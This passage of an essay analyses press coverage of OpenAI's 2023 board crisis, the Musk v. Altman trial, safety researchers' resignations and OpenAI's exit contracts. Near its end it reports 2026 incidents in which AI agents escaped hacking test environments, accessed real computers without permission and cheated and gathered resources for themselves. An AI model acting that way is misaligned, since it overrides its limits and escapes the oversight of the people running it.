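Toner thought the press had greatly overplayed her paper. She said Altman damaged trust by lying to other directors about her to try to get her off the board. This happened in late October 2023, when the directors were already talking seriously about firing him. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal had reported the same manoeuvre earlier, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*.

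In October 2025, lawyers in Musk's case questioned Sutskever under oath. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that the outside directors had asked him for evidence and that he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever did not send it to Altman because he feared that Altman would "just find a way to make" the board's discussions "disappear".

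The memo's evidence was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who briefly replaced Altman. Sutskever had not checked her accounts with several of the people they concerned, and when a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

One section, on safety, accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's view of the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. The accusation concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed it, he replied, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He had not decided that the accusation was false, but he said he had learned that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

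His interests could bias his account either way. He had wanted Altman removed for at least a year and had waited for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. But when he testified, he still held a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

The 2026 trial added testimony before a jury. On video, Toner described a pattern of behaviour by Altman concerning "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. Altman denied being dishonest. Sutskever confirmed the memo and called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

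### Which explanations held up

The board's own explanation for firing Altman has the most support. Three of the four directors who fired him described the same concern under oath, and WilmerHale's lawyers accepted it as the real reason. Whether Altman was dishonest remains in dispute. Much of Sutskever's evidence was second-hand, and the directors never put their case to Altman before firing him.

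The theory of a split over safety was partly right. Most reporters described the split as a fight over whether to go fast or slow, a version that the lawyers rejected and that nothing in Toner's list of examples supports. But safety was one of the subjects on which the directors felt they could not rely on Altman. If a board doubts what the chief executive says about safety checks, it can be unable to oversee a product even when it has no particular complaint about it.

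The split between cautious and hasty people also fits the record badly. Ingram, following press reports, put Sutskever on Toner's side, using Altman's attempt to remove her as evidence against him. Sutskever did agree with Toner about Altman, but he said in his deposition that he had found her article strange, that publishing it as a director was close to "obviously inappropriate", and that at one point he had supported asking her to leave.

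The claim that Q* led to the firing has not held up. None of the directors cites it as a reason in their accounts, and the review's finding about safety and pace makes it unlikely.

A real disagreement about OpenAI's purpose emerged, mostly after the firing. According to the staff letter, the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever confirmed that Toner had said something like this, in blunter words than his own. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think OpenAI was in them. The dispute was over who should be able to stop an AI project, and on what grounds, in a company whose directors had the formal power to do so.

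That weekend, by Sutskever's account, the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended quickly over practical obstacles. The testimony does not establish why the directors considered the merger. It could suggest that safety was behind the firing all along, since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and presented themselves as more careful. The directors could equally have been looking for new management for a company whose staff were about to leave.

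The word "coup" misdescribes the board's authority, because the directors had the power to dismiss their chief executive, which was one of the main reasons for having a board. It fits their methods better, since they acted in secret and waited for a favourable majority. Ingram used the word both for the firing and for Altman's reported attempt to remove Toner, so readers can't have learned much from it about who had the right to do what.

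The staff letter has a similar problem as evidence. Its seven hundred signatures decided the outcome, but the number doesn't show why most people signed. Some may have trusted Altman, while others may have feared for their jobs or wanted to protect the value of their shares. Sutskever signed weeks after accusing Altman of lying, and he testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

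### What people in the industry posted

Meanwhile, people who work in AI were explaining the affair to one another. *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy* (Stanusch and Rogers, 2026) examines their posts on LinkedIn and X. It does not measure how newspapers or broadcasters covered the affair.

In mid-December 2023, the researchers searched LinkedIn for Altman's name as plain text, a hashtag and an account tag, and collected about 1,900 posts from the previous month. For X, they ran six Google searches on phrases such as "AI safety" and "AI harms", listed 101 organisations from the results, and looked for three people with X accounts at each. This gave about 1,700 posts, of which only some 280 mentioned Altman or OpenAI. They used software to group posts by shared hashtags, mentions and reposts, then closely read a selection from each group, favouring posts with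 the most engagement.

They found three recurring pictures of AI:

- In what they call longtermism, machines more intelligent than people are on the way, and humanity must either align them with its values or prepare for extinction. Speculation about Q* belonged here.
- Regulatory ambivalence combined doubts that governments could regulate such a technology with calls for the tech industry to govern itself better.
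- Techno-hagiography made Altman a lone genius and returning hero. One post, in their paraphrase, cast him as a Hercules of technology.

Posts on X were more varied. Some users wanted governments to act urgently, and others attacked the dominance of white men in the industry.

Stanusch and Rogers argue that these pictures help the industry because talk of future superintelligence draws attention away from present harms, and talk of self-government presents companies as best placed to solve the problems they cause. The argument about self-government is persuasive, since the posts came days or weeks after a governance structure inside the industry had collapsed. The argument about extinction is harder to apply here. An industry that benefited from such fears would have little reason to welcome the removal of a leading chief executive by directors whom the press associated with those fears.

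Their method can show that the pictures existed, but not how common they were. The accounts on X belonged mostly to executives and managers, the searches were in English, and the platforms' rankings affected which posts appeared. The hero story resembles the press's comparison with Steve Jobs, which also featured a wronged founder who returned. The study was not designed to find out whether people on LinkedIn took the story from the news or reporters took it from people like Conway on X.

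### Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, according to Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026). He left after the other founders refused him more control. His lawsuit accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves, with help from Microsoft. He wanted Altman removed and an unspecified sum paid to fund OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI replied that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

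The legal question was therefore whether OpenAI's leaders had broken promises to a donor by building a very valuable business on a charity. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers on the opening day in late April 2026 that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Discussion of those risks mostly stayed outside the courthouse in Oakland, California, where protesters regularly gathered to denounce both men.

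On 18 May, after three weeks of evidence, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict rested on the deadline, the jury never decided whether anyone had betrayed the charity. In Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, the trial lawyer Ray Seilie said the case left open how far a charity may change its structure after making promises to donors and the public.

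### A contest of elites

Andy Lee Roth, editor-at-large at the media watchdog Project Censored, thinks the press wasted the trial. In *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites* (Roth, 2026), an opinion article first published in Truthout on 17 June, he argues that news organisations present AI as a contest among elites. He took his examples from 104 articles about the lawsuit, found through ProQuest's U.S. Major Dailies, a database of large American newspapers.

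Reporters repeatedly called Musk and Altman "titans" and wrote about their personalities, power struggles and courtroom clothes. The New York Times recommended the trial as a close view of how two enormously rich men behave under pressure. A Wall Street Journal article said the coming weeks would define Altman's legacy, and the Washington Post quoted a lawyer's view that he had gone toe-to-toe with the world's wealthiest man and won. Much of this is clear strategy framing, focused on winners, losers and motives.

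Roth found a rare exception, a Times report that quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Tegmark complained that the United States regulates sandwiches more heavily than AI.

Roth quotes from a collection of 104 articles, but he gives no search terms or dates, does not describe any coding, and reports no totals. His claim that the coverage "almost never" addressed wider issues therefore rests on his own reading. It may well be correct, but readers cannot check from his article whether the passages he quotes are typical or how many of the 104 articles dealt seriously with the law.

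The stakes he found missing also differ from the ones lab insiders argue about, such as alignment and whether careful companies should race. He wanted reporters to explain how AI shifts power across society, reinforces existing inequalities and damages the environment, and to show how ordinary people could influence it.

Some newsrooms openly treated the trial as drama. KQED, the public broadcaster in San Francisco, promoted its programme on the trial with soap-opera ingredients such as backstabbing and secret diaries, and its reading list included a WIRED article on the seat cushions people used in court. Reporters at Bay City News, a local news agency, wrote more than 30 stories about the lawsuit and used cartoons to tell it as a courtroom drama. They explained their reasons in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, under an illustration they had made with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

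The obvious reply to Roth is that the case was about character. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that two weeks of testimony had produced no decisive document, and quoted Gonzalez Rogers as saying that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". If the history of OpenAI depended on whether Musk or Altman was telling the truth, a reporter who examined their honesty was covering the case. The same applies to the invented dispute at Larkfield over whether its chief executive had lied to his board. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) reported a broader version of this view from the journalist Max Chafkin, who thought the trial had become a public test of the whole AI industry's credibility.

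The reply covers testimony about the memo, the false statements Toner alleged and what the founders promised Musk. It doesn't cover how the case ended, or the clothes, cushions and combined wealth of the parties that are a fair part of what Roth objects to. Jurors may have weighed somebody's honesty in deciding when Musk should have sued, but their verdict did not settle whose history of OpenAI was true. Afterward, a Bay City News report carried by The Mendocino Voice's *Musk v. Altman* described the deadline for suing as the least interesting of the important issues in the case. Most reporters probably agreed, and readers who had followed the personalities for three weeks may have been poorly prepared for the result.

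The judge's ruling did not restrict reporters either. She limited what lawyers could argue before a jury, and had good reason to, since a trial about whether AI might kill everyone would not have helped decide what a donor was owed. Toner's complaint that Altman had misinformed directors about safety processes gave reporters an easy way to connect his character to the company's safety.

### Five articles and the checklist

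On the substance checklist, two articles from 2023 and three from 2026 do as follows.

| Article | Claim | Evidence | Reply | Decision | Interests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 18 November 2023 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 2 of 5 |
| CJR, 30 November 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| Ortutay and O'Brien, 12 May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 of 5 |
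| Semafor, May 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 3 of 5 |
| Axios, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 4 of 5 |

Lichtenberg and Ivanova wrote a day after the firing, before the directors had given any evidence or Altman had answered the charge. They could hardly have scored much higher so early, though they could have spent fewer paragraphs on Apple.

Ingram did better by explaining what was at stake in the argument between fast and slow development, including the reply that talk of doom helps large companies by inviting rules only they can meet. He gave readers a good introduction to a real argument among AI researchers, but the directors had described a different dispute, and the firing had a different main cause. The checklist misses this kind of error because it measures how fully a story explains the disagreement the reporter chose, not whether that was the right disagreement to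 cover.

Ortutay and O'Brien, writing for the Associated Press, got full marks for a story that also mentioned the internet jokes about Altman's text messages. They set out the accusation of dishonesty, quoted the witnesses, gave Altman's denial and listed what each man stood to gain, including from the planned share offerings. But they reported that two former directors thought Altman untruthful without giving any example of what he was supposed to have been untruthful about. An example concerning safety would have connected the trial to the reason OpenAI had that kind of board.

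Semafor's short piece, published as the jury began its work, invited readers to sit back and enjoy the show. It is close to a pure strategy frame and probably deserves less than its three marks. It earns the mark for the decision by arguing that almost nothing depended on it: few start-ups begin as nonprofits with secret plans to become trillion-dollar companies, so the case would set no important precedent. Seilie, in Axios, thought the central question mattered and regretted that nobody had answered it. Choosing between these views requires knowing how many other charities might try the same thing, which neither article covers.

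Axios relied heavily on people from outside the AI companies. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, thought power and money had corrupted the industry, and an executive at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, objected to how few companies and people control AI. The article left out OpenAI's defence that Musk was suing to help a rival company, although OpenAI had just won the case.

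## Resignations from 2020 to early 2026 and the contracts that kept leavers quiet

Toner and Sutskever eventually explained themselves under oath. Most people who leave an AI company never have to, so reporters work from whatever the leaver publishes, which may be a long argument or two words. Some leavers were free to choose how much to write, but others had signed contracts that could cost them millions of dollars if they criticised their old employer. For years the public did not know about these contracts.

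### Two departures from Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020. With the linguist Emily Bender and others, she had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the large language models that Google and its rivals were building. The paper argued that training the models used a great deal of energy, that nobody could check so much scraped text for prejudice, and that readers would credit fluent software with understanding it did not have. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She replied with conditions and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google rejected them. Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. She wrote on Twitter that Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, had fired her.

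Much of the argument that followed was about whether Gebru had resigned or been fired. That was a fair question, since a company that dismisses a researcher over a paper also warns its other researchers. Dean also criticised the paper itself, saying it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Karen Hao, then at MIT Technology Review, obtained a copy and summarised its arguments within two days of Gebru's announcement, so readers could compare the two positions. Few later leavers left behind anything as complete for reporters to summarise.

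Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023. Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that Hinton had quit so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies before resigning. Hinton wrote on Twitter the same day that Metz had wrongly implied he left in order to criticise Google. He said he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that Google had "acted very responsibly".

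Hinton had no misconduct to reveal, though readers who took the first version to be about Google would have expected some. He had previously thought that general AI was decades away, and he had changed his mind. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gave that reason three years later and did not turn it into a complaint about Google. Hinton's correction also shows that staff can hold back without a contract to silence them, because they don't want to hurt a company they respect.

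### What Jan Leike complained about

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. Leike said that month, in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the team aimed to solve the problem by mid-2027 and that OpenAI was committing 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to the effort.

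The team needed so much computing power, which the industry calls compute, because it planned to automate its research. Developers correct today's models largely by having people judge their answers, which will fail once the answers are too complicated for people to judge. OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on a vast number of chips to do most of the remaining research.

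In December 2023 the team published an early experiment in which a small model stood in for the human supervisor. They trained the much stronger GPT-4 on the small model's answers, many of which were wrong. GPT-4 performed better than the small model, but not as well as it would have with correct answers. The result was mildly encouraging, and following it up required access to the company's largest models.

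Leike announced his departure on 15 May 2024 with the words "I resigned". Two days later he explained on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and thought the company should devote much more of its effort to security, monitoring, preparedness and safety. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". Headlines instead quoted his statement that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

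Eight reports from those two days give an idea of how much of the complaint reached readers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024) quoted the passage about compute and mentioned the 20 per cent pledge. So did a CNBC story that Newsio reposted as *OpenAI dissolves team focused on long-term AI risks* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) and The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’* each gave the compute shortage one sentence and did not mention the pledge.

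The other four stories did not mention the shortage, though the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, reported that Leike wanted more preparation for the next generation of models. AFP (2024) quoted his call for a "safety-first" company. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quoted his appeal to colleagues to "feel the AGI". Popular Science, in *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, reported that the exact details of his departure were unclear.

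Half the reports mentioned the technical complaint, and a quarter mentioned the promise of computing power that made it serious. None explained why the research needed so much computing power or reported whether the team had received what it was promised. The eight stories are not a random sample, and reporters wrote them quickly. A source on the team did tell TechCrunch that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised amount, according to OODA Loop.

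Four days after his first report, Kahn (2024) wrote in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent, according to about six people familiar with it. OpenAI set budgets for chips every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Five of the sources said that access got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, while one said the problem had existed from the start. A shortage that began in November could have resulted from Sutskever's vote against Altman, but an older one suggests that OpenAI had never made the research a priority.

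The pledge was also imprecise. OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of the compute it held in July 2023, spread over four years. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether that meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of it in the fourth. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* reports that a later New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 per cent. OpenAI might still have been on schedule on the most generous reading, but it closed the team in its first year. The refused requests are stronger evidence than the percentage because they don't depend on how anyone interprets the promise.

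Altman and Brockman answered Leike the next day. In Kahn's summary, they wanted to rely much more on testing models under development than on theoretical methods for making future ones safe. Leike's own research was experimental too, so they differed over which models to prepare for. The same disagreement about alignment, over whether developers can extend their methods one generation at a time, runs through all the labs. Lawfare, which publishes analysis of law and national security, made the case for Leike's team. Nobody could reliably prevent GPT-4 from trying to do harmful things, and that was tolerable only because it was bad at them. The team's job was to solve the problem before a more capable system existed.

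Axios reported the reply as a promise that OpenAI was willing to delay releases, and ended its story by saying that people who want to slow AI down were "in retreat across the AI industry". That may have been a fair reading of who was winning, but it didn't address whether testing current models is enough.

### Sutskever's warm farewell

Sutskever's announcement, three days before Leike's thread, contained no complaint. He called OpenAI's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident it would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". Reporters still treated the resignation as a protest. Bloomberg wrote that he had clashed with Altman over the speed of development, and Popular Science wrote that he had left "allegedly over similar concerns" to Leike's. Eight months later Fortune (2025) noted that he had still not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety.

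Sutskever's memo to the directors shows that reporters were right to doubt his farewell. But they wrongly assumed that his grievance was the speed of AI development, the explanation that had dominated coverage of Altman's firing. A month after leaving, Sutskever founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, which was reason enough to leave.

### The exit papers

On the day Leike explained his resignation, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed why so few other former OpenAI staff had done the same, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). She had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave people when they left. It contained a non-disparagement clause that barred them from criticising the company for life, and they could not acknowledge that the agreement existed.

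OpenAI enforced these terms through equity, the stake in the company that makes up much of an employee's pay. Equity vests in stages, and staff normally treat vested equity as theirs. Under OpenAI's terms, anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity. A contract usually requires each side to give something, and in return for lifelong silence, OpenAI let people keep what they had already earned.

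Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had refused to sign, though he expected to lose a very large sum by doing so. This left him free to speak to Piper when others could not. OpenAI first told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not. When she asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied that the statement "reflects reality."

Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. Piper's second report, which Vox published on 22 May, was based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. They show how the pressure worked:

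- Leavers had 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity, and in two cases OpenAI gave them only seven days to accept the full termination papers. When one asked for another week, the company refused.
- When a former employee hired a lawyer and held out, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and warned that he would be unable to sell it. OpenAI was a private company, so staff could usually sell only in the occasional sales it organised. Equity that nobody can sell is worth very little to its owner.
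- The company's incorporation papers gave it discretion to decide who could take part in those sales, and to reduce the equity of anyone it dismissed to zero.

Altman had signed the incorporation papers in April 2023, though he may not have read every clause, since chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. Still, other facts make it harder to believe that he did not know about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before Vox did. Kwon had also signed a separation letter that set out the 60-day condition.

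In April 2025, twelve former employees asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit for permission to submit their views, Fortune (2025) reported. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to employees about how much he had known about the exit terms. Markov had gone to work for Anthropic, a competitor, but he made the accusation in a court filing under his own name, which exposed him to more risk than an anonymous quotation would have.

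After Piper's second report, OpenAI removed the clauses from its standard papers and promised not to take anyone's vested equity. It also released former staff from their promises not to criticise the company, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. OpenAI did not say who had mutual clauses. Senior people are more likely to negotiate them, so the exception may apply to those who know the most. On equity sales, OpenAI said only that it did not expect to change its practice of letting former staff sell at the same price.

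Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. One of its founders acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns.

### Anonymous sources and hints

The terms affected the news in ways readers could not see. Kahn's sources asked him not to name them because they feared losing their jobs, equity or both. His readers could learn that about six people agreed, but not whether they had worked together, which of them had left, or what they might gain from embarrassing OpenAI. Bloomberg's explanation for Leike's exit, that Sutskever's departure was the "last straw", came from one unnamed person describing private conversations.

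Nobody would explain the departures in the three days before Leike's thread, so people guessed. Piper listed the theories that circulated: OpenAI had forced the two men out, the November crisis had eventually led them to leave, or they were protesting against a secret and dangerous project. Only the last theory concerned safety, and as far as anyone has shown, it was wrong.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale with later exits. Improve the News' *OpenAI*, a news digest about two leaders leaving the company and a third going on leave, sorted the coverage into three "narratives". In one, staff who cared about safety had lost trust in the company's leadership. In another, Altman was charismatic and inspired loyalty, and in the third he had become a villain. The safety narrative came closest to the dispute, but it didn't explain what the staff wanted OpenAI to do differently.

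Silence also weakened stories in which people did speak. In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter by current and former lab staff about the right to warn the public, and took his concerns to the New York Times at the same time. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the group's charges thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the newspaper was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories' contracts might explain why they said so little. Microsoft later changed its account and confirmed that it had run a small test before the joint safety board had reviewed it, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss the complaint for being second-hand.

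### Departures after OpenAI changed its terms

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how the company and society should prepare for AGI. He left in October 2024, five months after the company dropped the clauses, and published a long essay about his departure. "Neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", he wrote, and the world was not ready either. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He wanted to publish more freely than the company's rules allowed and to be a more independent voice on policy.

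Fortune (2024) accurately reported that Brundage was leaving OpenAI to work "with fewer constraints". But it paired his story with that of another former researcher, who accused OpenAI of breaking copyright law, and concluded that both cases raised serious questions about the company's methods, culture and direction. This made Brundage's main point, which was about governments and every lab, come across as criticism of OpenAI.

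Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 and posted his letter to colleagues on X. He wrote that the "world is in peril" from a whole series of crises, not only AI and biological weapons. Business Today (2026) quoted his warning that humanity was approaching a threshold at which its wisdom would have to grow as fast as its power. He also wrote that it was hard to let stated values govern what people do in an organisation under pressure. He planned to write and study poetry. According to Particle's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Mrinank Sharma Resigns After Public ‘World In Peril’ Warning*, he also listed his work, including research on AI that flatters its users, defences against people using AI to make biological weapons, and a study of how assistants can distort human judgement.

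Headlines about Sharma's resignation focused on his warning of peril and on poetry. *AI safety leader says 'world is in peril'* led with both and described the warning as cryptic. Business Today placed the letter in the context of Anthropic's search for a $350 billion valuation and its move from safety-first laboratory to commercial powerhouse, and Hawley (2026), in *A 'World in Peril'*, mentioned the company's rapid growth and doubts about the stability of its leadership. These are business frames, and Sharma had given reporters little else to work with. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) noted that many commentators suggested compromises on safety had driven him out, though he had not written that.

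The same week, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained why in a New York Times opinion essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.* Hitzig argued that people had confided their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts to the chatbot, and that a company earning money from advertisers would face growing pressure to use what it knew about them, whatever its initial rules. She did not object to advertising as such, but she suggested other ways to pay for the service and independent control over the data. Her argument concerned incentives and present harms rather than extinction.

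Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had also closed that team around this time and moved its seven members elsewhere. The Next Web called the team the successor to Leike's, but OpenAI had created it to promote the company's mission of benefiting humanity, which is different from research on controlling AI. The shared word "alignment" made it easy to add the closure to a list of abandoned safety projects. Journalists treated Sharma's letter, Hitzig's essay and the reorganisation as evidence of one trend, though each involved a different concern.

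### Does a vague farewell mean there is no argument?

Critics of people who resign over safety often ask why they don't describe the danger if it is so great. The question is reasonable, and the answer varies by case.

A contract is a good explanation for the silence of staff who left OpenAI between 2019 and May 2024. They had a lot of money at stake and could not tell anyone why they were quiet. Their silence is therefore no evidence about whether they had an argument. Someone who left to earn more elsewhere would have signed the same papers.

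Leike may have first posted only "I resigned" because he was waiting to explain himself until he no longer worked at OpenAI. The Associated Press reported that his last day was Thursday 16 May, and he posted his explanation on Friday. Piper ended her article by treating the short post as an example of a contract keeping a leaver quiet, but Leike criticised OpenAI before it had released anyone from the clauses, so the contract did not stop him in the end. Gizmodo (2024) wrote that he had explained himself "vaguely", but it also reported his specific complaint that his team had struggled to get enough compute for crucial research.

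Kokotajlo had refused the exit agreement, so a promise not to criticise OpenAI cannot explain why his criticism was so general. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, a judgement about people and the future that no leaked document could prove. Employees of technology companies also ordinarily promise to protect their employer's secrets, and OpenAI did not lift that duty when it dropped the promise not to criticise. By August 2024 Kokotajlo was giving details he was free to give, telling Fortune (2024) how far resignations had reduced the staff working on long-term risks.

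Outsiders can't tell why Sutskever's farewell was so cheerful. He may have been bound by a mutual non-disparagement clause, he had equity to protect, and he was about to start a company that would need investors. His later testimony shows that he already had a detailed case against Altman when he wrote it. Given his position, the message is weak evidence that he left content.

Sharma's letter is the clearest case in which a contract does not appear to explain what a leaver left unsaid. No report has identified a term that restrained him, and Anthropic had said that it would not use such terms against people with safety concerns. He wrote at length and chose to discuss values and several global crises. The letter offers little support for the argument that Anthropic is reckless. The research he listed contains plenty of arguments about AI, but reporters covered the letter and mostly ignored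 the research.

Hitzig and Brundage show that leavers can be specific without revealing confidential information. Outsiders could check Hitzig's reasoning about advertising and Brundage's about the state of policy. That is harder for a leaver whose complaint depends on an unreleased test or an internal budget. A reporter can help by asking what the person is forbidden to discuss and printing the answer, so that readers can tell whether the person is withholding an argument or doesn't have one.

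### What whistleblower law has added

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes or breaches of regulations, but much of what worries lab researchers is legal. No law obliged OpenAI to give the Superalignment team its chips, for example. The exit terms, however, may have been illegal. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from taking concerns to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to do so.

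California went further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models may not use contracts or threats to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

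Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 to protect AI workers who report security failures, dangers or breaches of law. In November 2025 the European Union's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports of breaches of the AI Act.

California's law does not protect reports to journalists. An employee who discovers that a company has hidden a dangerous test result now has some legal protection for telling the attorney general, but may still breach a confidentiality agreement by telling a newspaper. The law probably wouldn't cover Leike's complaint at all, because a dispute over how many chips a research team gets is hard to present as a specific danger. Someone in his position who wanted the public to hear such a complaint today would still have to post it themselves and hope that reporters looked past the most quotable line.

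## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic seven months after Mrinank Sharma had left the company with a letter about a world in peril. Coxon gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He was a 27-year-old Briton who had studied mathematics, and he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a new model learns from vast amounts of data. He gave reporters better material than Sharma had, because his argument was about AI companies, it followed a summer of incidents that anyone could look up, and several colleagues answered him in public.

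### Models that broke out of their tests

AI companies test how well their models can hack by having them attack targets inside a sealed-off computer system. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that models had broken out of test systems and accessed real computers without permission, according to the Associated Press story in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The best-known target was Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, said in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that hundreds of agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, worked together on the attack.

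Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say the trouble began in May, when agents inside OpenAI escaped and reached the internet. By their account, the agents became much more active online in June and began hacking other companies in July. OpenAI told the public at the end of July, but people learned only in August that the episode was much worse than the company's first announcements had implied. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had published a book of the same title a year earlier, arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they had reason to stress the most alarming details. They repeat the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of groups of the agents as secret "civilizations" that chose leaders and looked into their own mortality.

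The main dispute about alignment is whether failures will show up while models are still weak enough for people to catch them. These failures did, in models that nobody thinks could have wiped out humanity. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated. That favours people who expect to correct each generation of models before building the next. But more than two months passed between the first escapes and OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI knew for most of that time, it was slow to tell anyone, and if it didn't, its monitoring was poor.

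The break-outs are weaker evidence about what a more capable model would want. They happened during tests of hacking ability, so a sceptic can say the software was following instructions to break into computers and got the targets wrong. Someone more worried would point out that nobody had told it to leave the test, and that it also cheated and gathered resources for itself.

By early September, leaders of the AI companies were asking for restraint. Sam Altman told officials at a G20 summit that "some things are going to go very wrong with cybersecurity" unless people acted urgently. On Sunday 6 September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a blog post calling for an industry-wide, coordinated slowdown and for governments to step in. Dario Amodei had also urged the industry to slow down. The Journal reported all this in its first story about Coxon, which the Greek newspaper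 To Vima republished. On 28 August, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Nolan.

### Seven posts

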